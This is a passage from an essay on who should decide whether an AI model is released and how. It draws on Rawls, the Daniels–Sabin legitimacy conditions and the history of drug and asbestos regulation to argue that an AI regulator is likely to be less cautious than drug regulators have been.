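The last row covers who decides and how, which the example ignores. The gain of 10 units a month might go to the developer's owners and customers, while the loss of 2,000 falls on hospital patients who have never used the model. A policy passes a standard cost-benefit analysis if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they actually compensate them.

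Somebody also has to set *p*. The developer knows the model best but profits from a low estimate, while a company that sells safety tests profits from a high one. An official who chooses the estimate, or the method of averaging estimates, in practice decides whether there will be a test.

Rawls (1921–2002), an American philosopher, argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that citizens and officials owe one another reasons that people of different beliefs can accept. The Warnock committee had looked for such reasons when it considered embryos. Rawls called this public reason and intended it for constitutional questions and basic justice. A decision to build machines more capable than people probably qualifies, unlike a routine software update.

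The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin gave a more practical answer in 1997. They were studying how American health insurers decided which treatments to pay for, where patients and insurers were unlikely ever to agree on one principle for dividing limited money. They proposed four conditions under which people could accept a decision as legitimate:

1. Publicity: the decision and the reasons for it are open to everyone.
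2. Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on the question.
3. Revision and appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the body can change it when new evidence or arguments appear.
4. Enforcement: someone makes sure that the body meets the first three conditions.

In the example, officials would publish the experts' estimates and explain how they combined them. The developer could argue that *p* was too high, and the hospitals that it was too low. The White House's unpublished framework of August 2026 fails the first condition, which makes the other three hard to satisfy.

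Two bodies could meet all of Daniels and Sabin's conditions and still reach opposite decisions about releasing the model, and a fair hearing won't comfort anyone if the decision leads to a catastrophe. Timing also matters more for AI than for health insurance. If the developer appeals against a test, each month of delay loses another 10 units. If the hospitals appeal after a downloadable model is released, winning may come too late to help them. A fair procedure for irreversible steps therefore has to give the people at risk a hearing before the release, even though nobody yet knows exactly who they are.

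### Does the office shape the ethic?

A governing body may adopt one ethical rule but gradually come to apply another. The officials Max Weber described work from files and written rules and answer to superiors, so they might give too much weight to what they can count and what they could later be blamed for.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues, with good evidence, that officials turn to numbers when outsiders distrust them. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and harbours, adopted increasingly standardised cost-benefit calculations to defend itself against constant challenges from railways, power companies and rival agencies. French state engineers, whose elite position was more secure, relied more on their own judgement. Outsiders are likely to distrust any new AI regulator too.

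The evidence about blame comes mainly from drug regulation. An official who approves a dangerous drug may face hearings and headlines, but patients who die waiting for a good one rarely know it existed. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, who headed the Food and Drug Administration, said he could find no case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug. Sam Peltzman, one of the economists behind the theory of capture, found in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after Congress tightened the law in 1962, with little sign that their quality had improved. He probably overestimated the law's effect, because the decline began before 1962 and also occurred in other countries.

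In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat instead asked what chance of approving a useless drug would do the least harm overall. The usual standard for trials allows a 2.5 per cent chance. They calculated that the best figure for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few treatments, was about 24 to 28 per cent, so the standard was much too cautious. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best figure was 1.2 to 1.5 per cent, so the standard was slightly too lax. The problem here may be less officials' fear of blame than the use of one general rule, of the kind Weber admired, for very different cases.

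Regulators have also been far too slow to restrict dangerous products. British factory inspectors reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. The inspectors' warning was accurate, but for decades nothing in the way their office was set up ensured an adequate response. In a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and judged only four to be genuine false alarms. One was food irradiation, which the Danish parliament had restricted after a citizens' conference, so a lay panel can be over-cautious too. Their count leaves out useful products that officials approved too slowly, so it does not measure over-caution as a whole.

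Sunstein reports that similar agencies differ in how cautious they are, which suggests that bureaucratic form does not produce a fixed bias. Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease. American rules on workplace risks were stricter than Swedish ones. He attributes much over-caution to ordinary psychology, which voters and officials share.

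The Food and Drug Administration shifted towards faster drug approval without changing its basic form. In the late 1980s AIDS activists drew attention to patients harmed by delay, and the agency created faster routes to approval. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although agency staff disputed some of the data. Whether officials meet a deadline is easy to measure, and this seems to have pushed them towards too little caution.

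Officials seem to avoid whichever mistake outsiders can see and blame them for. For drug regulators, that was long the mistake of approving a harmful drug, because the victims of delay were scattered and unaware. With AI, the main losers from a three-month test are a few rich companies that know exactly what each week costs them, while the people exposed to a slightly higher *p* cannot tell that anything has happened to them. Until the public can trace a disaster to a particular release, an AI regulator is likely to be less cautious than the history of drug approval suggests.
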